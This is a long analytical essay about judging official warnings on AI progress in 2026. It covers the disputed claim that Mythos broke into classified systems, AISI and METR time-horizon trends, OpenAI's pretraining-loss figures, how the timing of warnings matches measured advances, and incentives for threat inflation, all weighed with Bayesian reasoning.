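Some of the detail may have been lost before Warner heard anything. The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing* reports that senators questioned Rudd's lack of experience in digital warfare and intelligence at his confirmation hearing, and that he replied he would draw on current officials' insights. He was therefore probably passing on a summary from his technical staff. His exact words to Warner are not public.

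Warner's own wording also changed. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'* (2026) quotes him on 16 April on Mythos's "ability" to "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". By June he spoke of this as something that had happened. He may have learned of the test in between, or he may have been describing the same briefing more loosely. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview by 19 April, so the test could have come before both remarks.

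At the hearing, Warner was arguing that Congress should make testing of advanced models mandatory. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a post on a personal blog, gives a longer version of his remark, in which Warner thanks God that the tool was Anthropic's and warns against relying on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO". He did not describe the conditions of the test, and his argument did not depend on them. The sentence that later spread does not make clear that there was a test.

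The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* quoted that sentence on 14 June, in a passage about how powerful AI had become, and did not mention a test either. Social media users then turned the sentence into "NSA confirms a breach". The article's author, Shashank Joshi, said on X that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. His wording shows that he was inferring this, and he did not claim to know how the test worked.

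Journalists introduced further errors, some of them while reporting the correction:

- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped the word "almost" from the headline.
- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* dated the test to 11 June, the day Warner spoke. His hearing began at ten that morning, so the date is almost certainly wrong. The article then used it to present the test as the missing reason for the next day's export order. It also reported Joshi's guess about the conditions as fact.
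- TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* told readers that the US government had "confirmed" the matter. Its evidence was one senator's remark and one unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic had both declined to comment to the Associated Press.

On 26 June, after the correction, Dragoman Digest's *Washington pulls its most powerful AI offline* (2026) repeated the claim without mentioning a test.

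Warner did not make clear which systems he meant. "Our classified systems" could mean the NSA's if the agency's head said it, or the whole government's if a senator did. "Almost all" could refer to every classified system in the country or only to those in the test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* took it to mean the systems the model "was tested against". That reading is more plausible, since testing nearly every classified system would be an enormous undertaking.

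### What the claim still supports

A reader can reasonably believe that Mythos found flaws in some well-protected government systems within hours during an authorised test, because Warner and the unnamed official agree on that much. They were probably describing the same test, so their accounts should not count as two results. Neither the Associated Press nor The Economist quotes another legislator who heard the same from Rudd.

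The model was probably Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. The NSA also had Mythos 5, which some of its staff lost access to under the export order, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

Bayes' rule can help weigh the two accounts. Suppose a reader thinks it equally probable that Mythos got into the systems within hours and that it only found flaws in them. The reader guesses that there is a 90% chance Warner would have spoken as he did if Mythos got in. If it only found flaws, the reader puts the chance at 50%, because people often describe finding a serious flaw as breaking in. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so the probability of a real break-in rises from 50% to about 64%.

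The official's caution is evidence against a real break-in. If an official would be this cautious with probability 0.2 after a real break-in and 0.7 after a search that only found flaws, the likelihood ratio is about 0.29, and the probability of a real break-in falls to about 34%. These numbers are guesses, but under them a reader who read only Warner's remark would think a real break-in about twice as likely as one who also read the official's.

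The NSA's silence is almost no evidence of how badly the test went, because the agency would normally decline to discuss flaws in classified systems, whether minor or severe. Warner's later silence is also ambiguous. In a Senate speech on 21 July, published by his office as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he proposed mandatory testing for the most advanced models but did not repeat the claim about classified systems. He may have learned that it was overstated, or officials may have asked him to stop talking about a secret test.

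A few facts would fix the meaning of the claim, and officials could probably release some of them without helping an attacker:

- **Starting access.** Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so the testers probably had to place the model inside or give it the systems' code. Breaking in from outside would be a much greater feat than taking over a network from an employee's account.
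- **Active defenders.** Security staff who can see an attack can cut it off. AISI's range in April had no defenders, and nobody has said whether the classified systems did.
- **Human help.** Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its operations. If people chose the targets or rescued failed attempts, the result shows what a team with the model could do.
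- **The count.** "Almost all" means little without the number of systems in the test and a definition of breaking in.
- **Comparisons.** Readers would need to know how human testers and older models did on the same systems with the same access.

Comparisons with human experts and older models matter most for judging the speed of progress. Suppose Mythos got into nine of ten systems. If expert humans also got into nine but took three weeks, the model's advantage was speed. If Claude Opus 4.6 got into eight, the systems were weak and Mythos was only slightly better, but if Opus 4.6 got into only one, capability had jumped. Warner's "not in weeks" suggests a comparison with humans, but he gave no figures and didn't mention older models. His remark is therefore some evidence about how capable models were in the spring of 2026, but almost none about how fast they were improving.

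Outside testers could not easily supply the missing evidence that June. The export order had blocked AISI's access to Mythos, and The Economist reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports. CAISI was publishing again in July, but its reports that month assessed Chinese models.

### What the Five Eyes agencies forecast

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) raises a different problem, because readers have the whole text and can still disagree about what it predicts. The heads of six organisations, two of them American, signed this three-page appeal to business leaders. They named no model and cited no test, incident or figure.

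Their central forecast was that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform cyber attack and defence in "months" rather than years. This could be about any of three things.

The warning could be about capability, meaning that within months developers would have models better at hacking than industry expected. The agencies' reference to industry's expectations supports this reading, though they never spelled out what those expectations were.

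The agencies' warning could mean that far more people would soon be able to use abilities that a few restricted models already had. That was reasonable to expect in June 2026, but the agencies did not mention public release, restricted access or open-weight models.

The warning could instead be about attacks. This reading best suits the agencies' intended readers, who need to know when their own organisations will be in more danger. But the agencies also wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster", so on this reading part of the change had already begun.

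Grammatically, the forecast seems to refer to the transformation of attack and defence, which would require some of all three. "Months" also has no upper limit. It could mean three months or eighteen, and a company would plan very differently for each. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose an event and a deadline, because the agencies supplied neither.

Near the end, they used "months" again, writing that frontier AI was developing so rapidly that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This is sensible advice about how often to review a security plan, but readers could mistake it for a measurement of speed. The sentence does not imply that progress had sped up, since a plan would also go out of date within months at the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated earlier.

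The agencies recommended that leaders disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, replace outdated software, restrict who can log in to critical systems and rehearse for a breach. "These actions are not new," they acknowledged, "but are now urgent". Old advice can still suit a new danger, because faster patching is the right response if attackers find flaws faster. But these steps would be useful even if the forecast were wrong, so the agencies risked little by issuing the warning and needed little evidence to justify it. They would probably have issued something similar if models had kept improving at the old rate, so the warning is weak evidence of a speed-up.

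### How the forecast grew stronger in the retelling

CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* presented the statement as a forecast that models able to wreak havoc were only "months away" from the public. It named Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak as examples, and added that the abilities would spread despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. None of this is in the agencies' text. The reporter may have been right about where AI was heading, and explained that open-source models had usually run six to eight months behind the leading companies. But the reporter's argument is separate from the agencies' statement and has its own evidence, so a reader who wants to hold the agencies to a prediction should use the agencies' own words.

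Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the statement underscored what his committee had heard from industry leaders, that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI. The agencies had not mentioned China. Garbarino was attaching their authority and their unit of time to a claim from his own committee's briefings and hearings. A reader could easily conclude that six agencies had assessed China's progress.

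Retelling can also weaken a claim. The agencies wrote, without qualification, that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In a summary line above DiMolfetta's article, this became a claim only that frontier AI "could" accelerate attacks and defence.

### How much weight secret evidence deserves

There is a good case for giving some weight to security agencies' warnings even when the agencies cannot show their evidence. They are among the best-informed sources, because they see attacks that victims never make public and can test models on systems closed to outsiders. If a model finds a flaw in a classified network, publishing the details before engineers have fixed it would be reckless.

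But that credit should depend on the agency's record, and a claim that nobody can check adds nothing to a record. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from past results, makes the point clearly. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how reliable an agency is and regards every rate of accuracy as equally probable. If the agency turns out to be right in s of n similar claims that the reader can check, the probability that its next claim is right is

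(s + 1) / (n + 2)

An agency that was right in 8 of 10 checked claims gets 9/12, or 75%. If an agency has made 40 claims that no one could check, it stays at its starting score of 1/2, even if all 40 were right.

A warning also deserves extra weight for secret evidence only if officials say they have some. Rudd's agencies had run a test, so Warner's remark had some evidence behind it. The Five Eyes agencies didn't mention any intelligence, and public evidence from the spring, such as AISI's test of Mythos Preview, would have been enough to prompt their statement. Treating that statement as a hint of something worse would mean assuming evidence the agencies didn't mention.

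Officials can reveal part of the evidence behind a warning. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). They said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

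Here too, the headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) claimed far more than the agency had. But this time the companies explained part of the evidence within days. Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) describes a joint statement of 5 December in which Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government's post-quantum standards were not affected.

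The companies also acted on the warning. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they brought forward the move of their own systems to new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a change is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence than another statement that they believed the danger was real. It does not show how serious the weaknesses are, since a company with so much to protect might do the same for a moderate risk.

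This tells readers more than they knew in June. They now know who made the discoveries, that AI models were involved, and roughly what is and isn't at risk. They still can't tell how fast the models had improved, because the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Agencies could let readers check secret claims later without revealing them now. The NSA could publish a cryptographic hash of a classified test report, as Anthropic did in April for its unreleased reports on software flaws, and release the report once engineers had repaired the affected systems. The hash would prove only that the report had existed, unaltered, since the hash was published. Readers would still have to judge whether the test was sound, but they could add its result to the agency's track record.

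## Comparing warnings with measured progress

Several groups now publish regular measurements of how fast AI models are improving. Readers can use them to check whether the speed officials describe matches what was measured, and whether a warning came before or after a measured advance. Both checks work best for hacking, because AISI has estimated how fast models are improving at it.

### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

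A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025. It describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

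AISI applies the method to hacking. Its staff start with a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. They define each task's length as the time a cyber expert would take to complete it. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and rely on experts' estimates for the rest.

Each model then attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI allows 100 million on its cyber ranges, but giving every model the same limit makes older and newer models comparable.

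Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

Here P is the probability of success on a task that takes an expert time T, and k sets how steeply P falls as T increases. When T equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. AISI's May 2026 analysis focuses on the 80% horizon, the value of T at which P is 80%, which equals h / 4^(1/k). If k were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

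AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The model should therefore succeed four times out of five on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's and the token limit is the same.

Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. A 16-minute horizon grows to about 27 minutes in six months if d is 8 months, and to about 39 minutes if d is 4.7 months. After a year, it reaches about 45 and 94 minutes respectively. An error of a few minutes in one model's horizon could hide much of the difference at six months, so AISI needs results from several models over a long period to tell the two rates apart.

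### From eight months to 4.7

AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate about 1.7 times as fast.

In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have recognised a speed-up that had probably begun more than a year earlier. Its 4.7-month doubling time covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The eight-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023, so it includes slower years. AISI also called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth could have been faster.

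Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its tasks were too easy for these models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. When a model completes every task, the curve never falls to 80%, so the test can show only that the horizon is long.

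AISI also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so it is uncertain how long those tasks take people, and another set of long tasks might have given different horizons. The token limit, by contrast, understates what models can do. AISI found that without it, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version tested in April, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The result on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, because a difference at least that large would arise about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally able. The success on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence, since no model had completed it before. A developer can evidently make a model better at hacking without releasing a new one, and people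 who follow only product announcements would miss the improvement.

Neither range had active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. AISI's results are therefore evidence that models are rapidly getting better at hacking tasks, but not that successful attacks on well-defended companies are doubling at the same rate.

### Software tasks

METR's own time horizons cover a wider set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time the tasks, METR hires skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. Each model makes six attempts at each task, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

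The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or 196 days, from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) confirmed when it revised its task set in January. AISI used METR's results at 80% success to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The change from 7 to 4.2 months is again a speed-up by a factor of about 1.7. This supports AISI's estimate well because METR used different tasks, though any flaw in the shared method would affect both results.

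Recent software figures are also very uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6, released only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, had reached about 12 hours.

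The exponential formula gives a doubling time from two horizons:

d = t × ln 2 / ln(H₁/H₀)

If the time horizon rose from 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2.5 months, the doubling time is about 2 months. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, the doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to two and a half years. An official who announces a new growth rate after one impressive model therefore has very little evidence for it.

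A statistical problem may also make growth look faster than it is. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian did not study AISI's hacking tasks, but if their difficulty also barely changes over a similar range, a model with a 16-minute horizon could soon reach a much longer one without improving much.

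Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

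Time horizons also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and its human testers knew less about each task than an employee would about a real job. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test.

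Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. Attacks on real organisations are closer to this internal work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, so growth in time horizons may overstate growth in the danger.

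### Broader measures of capability

AI could be improving faster at hacking and software than it is overall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

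Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reported METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot properly check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

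At least part of the speed-up has a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later, in which case progress in the best models did not speed up twice.

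In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. In late November, however, the lab's head called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The companies' own accounts therefore do not settle whether progress sped up across the industry in 2026.

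### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most dramatic acceleration appears in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which developers teach a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which amounts to

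loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The geometric average of these probabilities is 37% at a loss of 0.99 (e^−0.99) and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI has since got below 0.8.

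Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

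This does not mean that AI was becoming more capable seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining, including most of what makes reasoning models better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output to solve a problem, so capability can rise without much change in loss.

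OpenAI may also have been catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, its loss should fall more slowly again once that backlog is used up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation fairly well.

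The size of the break is uncertain too. Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it.

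| Measure | Approximate speed-up | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber time horizon | 1.7 times (8 to 4.7 months) | Probably late 2024 |
| METR's software time horizon | 1.7 times (7 to 4.2 months) | Late 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model of any company | 2 times | Mid to late 2024 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 2 times (1.3 to 3) | About October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7 times (4 to 10) | February 2026 |
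| Google DeepMind's internal index | None of significance | Not applicable |

Apart from the pretraining record, the speed-ups are about twofold at most, and the best-supported ones began in late 2024. The measurements are consistent with a 2026 warning that AI is improving much faster than it did in 2023, but none of them can yet provide evidence for a warning that progress has sped up in the past few weeks.

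### Matching the dates

The cyber warnings of 2026 may still have followed particular advances. Three such advances have firm dates and clear comparisons with earlier models: Mythos Preview on 7 April, OpenAI's Astra on 1 September, and AISI's results for two OpenAI models on 1 December.

The security company Irregular measured the Astra advance in tests it ran with OpenAI. On FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found several zero-day vulnerabilities that the older one had missed. Neither model solved any challenge at the "Elite" level, and Astra was hardly better at evasion, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51% for Sol.

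The table matches each main cyber warning with the nearest measured advance. For the warnings before 2026, it uses AISI's first growth estimate and its results for expert-level tasks.

| Warning | Nearest measured advance | Gap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | First expert-level tasks, from April 2025 | At least 15 months | Warning led |
| NCSC, May 2025 | First expert-level tasks, from April 2025 | Probably weeks | Roughly coincided |
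| AISI, 18 December 2025 | AISI's growth estimate, November 2025 | About a month | Warning followed |
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview, 7 April | None | Coincided |
| UK ministers, 15 April 2026 | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 8 days | Warning followed |
| Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury, 15 May 2026 | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 38 days | Warning followed |
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June 2026 | Astra, 1 September | 71 days | Warning led |
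| NCSC, 21 September 2026 | Astra, 1 September | 20 days | Warning followed |
| NCSC, 3 November 2026 | AISI's results, 1 December | 28 days | Warning led |
| NCSC, 24 November 2026 | AISI's results, 1 December | 7 days | Warning led |
| NCSC, 1 December 2026 | AISI's results, 1 December | None | Coincided |

Almost any date in 2026 was close to an advance, so even warnings issued at random would have had short gaps. If a warning falls at random between two advances that are g days apart, its average distance from the nearer one is g/4. The intervals between the three advances were 147 and 91 days. Weighting each by its length gives an average distance of about 31 days for a random date between April and December. The six warnings of 2026 that did not coincide with an advance came an average of 29 days from the nearest one, which is about what chance would produce.

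The timing of a warning is therefore weak evidence of a link to measured progress unless officials also name what prompted it. In April the ministers cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview, and in December the NCSC responded to AISI's results, so those warnings clearly followed measured advances. The NCSC based its September warning on a general argument and its November warning on software flaws and reports of attacks. The Five Eyes statement came 76 days after Mythos Preview and 71 days before Astra. It named neither a past result nor an expected model, so it is not clearly an early warning of Astra.

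Publication dates can also mislead. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February, but the public heard of a faster rate only in the ministers' letter two months later. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so officials may have known something about the results before 1 December. METR's measurements usually take at least one or two weeks, and it publishes them only when the model is public. A warning that seems to come before the evidence may rest on a test that nobody outside government has seen, although a reader shouldn't assume this without some sign of it.

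### Growth without alarm

Official warnings do not seem to track AI progress closely, since the best-supported speed-up of recent years did not produce a wave of them. Both AISI's and METR's time horizons have grown much faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but officials raised no alarm at the time comparable to that of April 2026. The most prominent reaction that winter was to DeepSeek's R1. It was a reasoning model, but American officials were mainly worried that a Chinese company had built it.

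The delay is understandable. Researchers need results from several models to detect a change in the growth rate, and in late 2024 they had very few. The new models also started from a low level. A doubling from eight hours to sixteen may threaten a bank even though one from ten minutes to twenty does not. Officials tend to respond when a model becomes able to do something harmful, which can happen long after growth has sped up, or without any speed-up.

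Mathematics is a clearer case, because AI results there are among the strongest signs of progress in 2026 and no government body seems to have issued a public warning about them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in the subject. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids, and gw thought the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. Techkoll reported that OpenAI announced in early December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a long-standing question about four-dimensional shapes.

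On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography. This was the closest any official warning came to covering AI's progress in mathematics, but the agencies issued it because the mathematics involved protects secrets. A proof about fluids doesn't threaten anyone a security agency has to defend, so the agencies would probably have kept quiet about it however fast AI was advancing. Their silence is therefore little evidence about the pace of progress. Someone who judged AI progress only by official warnings would have missed much of what happened that year.

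### Biology: concern ahead of laboratory evidence

Officials were early to worry about biological misuse. The Bletchley Declaration named biotechnology as a particular concern in November 2023, shortly before models first beat biologists with PhDs on the AI Security Institute's open-ended questions. The biologists scored 38%. The institute's comparison implies that the best models scored about 23% in 2022 and about 61% in 2025.

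Models also became better at practical advice. In late 2024 AISI saw the first models that could write feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and it later confirmed in a laboratory that some were workable. By 2025 models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. They still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

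AISI also studied whether AI helped people without a scientific background. Those who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have too.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did the laboratory work by hand, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks. This result is compatible with AISI's finding, because a novice can have good instructions but lack the skill to carry them out, and because the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Still, the contrast shows why rapid gains on written tests are weak support for a warning that amateurs can now make a virus.

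The trial is also becoming dated, since it tested models from mid-2025, about 18 months before December 2026. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a cyber time horizon would grow about 14-fold in that period. Nobody has a comparable growth rate for help in the laboratory, where a person's manual skill may limit progress however good the advice becomes. Evidence about the models of 2026 comes mostly from developers' own tests, and as late as July Anthropic was treating its newest model as dangerous in biology without claiming to have proved that it was. Current models could therefore help amateurs much more than the tested ones did, but the growth in test scores is not enough to establish this.

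## Asking what the warning body stands to gain or lose

Nobody has measured how much the models of late 2026 could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Without such measurements, readers depend more on the judgement of the officials who warn, and those officials have budgets, reputations and relationships to protect. These motives do not make a warning false, but they affect how likely officials were to issue it in the first place, and so how much a reader can learn from it.

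### How a motive changes the likelihood ratio

The earlier example of a warning based on an independent test had a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1). Now add a probability m that the officials would warn for some other reason, such as a coming budget decision, whatever the test showed:

likelihood ratio = (m + 0.8(1 − m)) / (m + 0.1(1 − m))

If m is 0.2, the ratio falls to 3, and if m is 0.5, it falls to about 1.6. A reader who started at 20% should move to 43% in the first case and 29% in the second, instead of 67%. Even a modest chance of a self-interested warning makes a warning much weaker evidence, because that chance is large compared with the chance of an honest false alarm.

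When a body has motives to stay silent, its warning deserves extra weight only if strong evidence can overcome its reluctance and weak evidence cannot. If officials suppressed half their warnings at random, the top and bottom of the fraction would both halve, and the ratio would still be 8. Suppose instead that they would speak with probability 0.4 if growth had sped up and 0.02 if it had not. The ratio is then 20, and a warning raises the reader's probability of a speed-up from 20% to 83%. Their silence is weak evidence against a speed-up, with a ratio of about 0.61 (0.6/0.98), and lowers the 20% only to 13%.

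The same body can gain from overstating one claim and understating another. A ministry that promotes its country's AI industry, for example, has reason to talk up what the models can do and play down weaknesses in their safeguards. Readers therefore need to consider the body's motive for each claim, because knowing only that it is biased isn't enough to judge whether a particular claim is likely to be overstated or understated.

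### Reasons to warn

Officials who miss a threat may face an inquiry, while the public soon forgets most unnecessary warnings. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) mentions a pressure called "accountability ping-pong", in which intelligence agencies react to their latest mistake and so keep changing how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate. After a miss, they have good reason to warn more readily.

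In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of why intelligence failures recur, Betts (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues told him they expected war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." He would have been right in about 96% of those years, but wrong in the two when a correct forecast mattered most.

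Betts argued that governments cannot prevent such failures by reorganising their agencies, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He thought the usual remedies, including routine worst-case analysis, either were impractical or created new problems. If leaders tend to ignore correct warnings, officials also have a reason to word the next one more strongly than the evidence justifies.

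Agencies can also gain money and powers from a threat. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) applied the political science concept of threat inflation to cybersecurity. They defined it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Security spending brings large gains to a few contractors and agencies but costs each taxpayer very little, so the beneficiaries lobby hard and few people resist.

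Brito and Watkins found that officials and experts had supported alarming claims with weak evidence. One common statistic was that outsiders probed the Pentagon's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They compared these probes to trying doorknobs to see if they were locked. Anonymous intelligence sources told the television programme *60 Minutes* that hackers had caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but investigators there blamed soot on the insulators. The same programme interviewed a former head of the NSA who had become a vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor.

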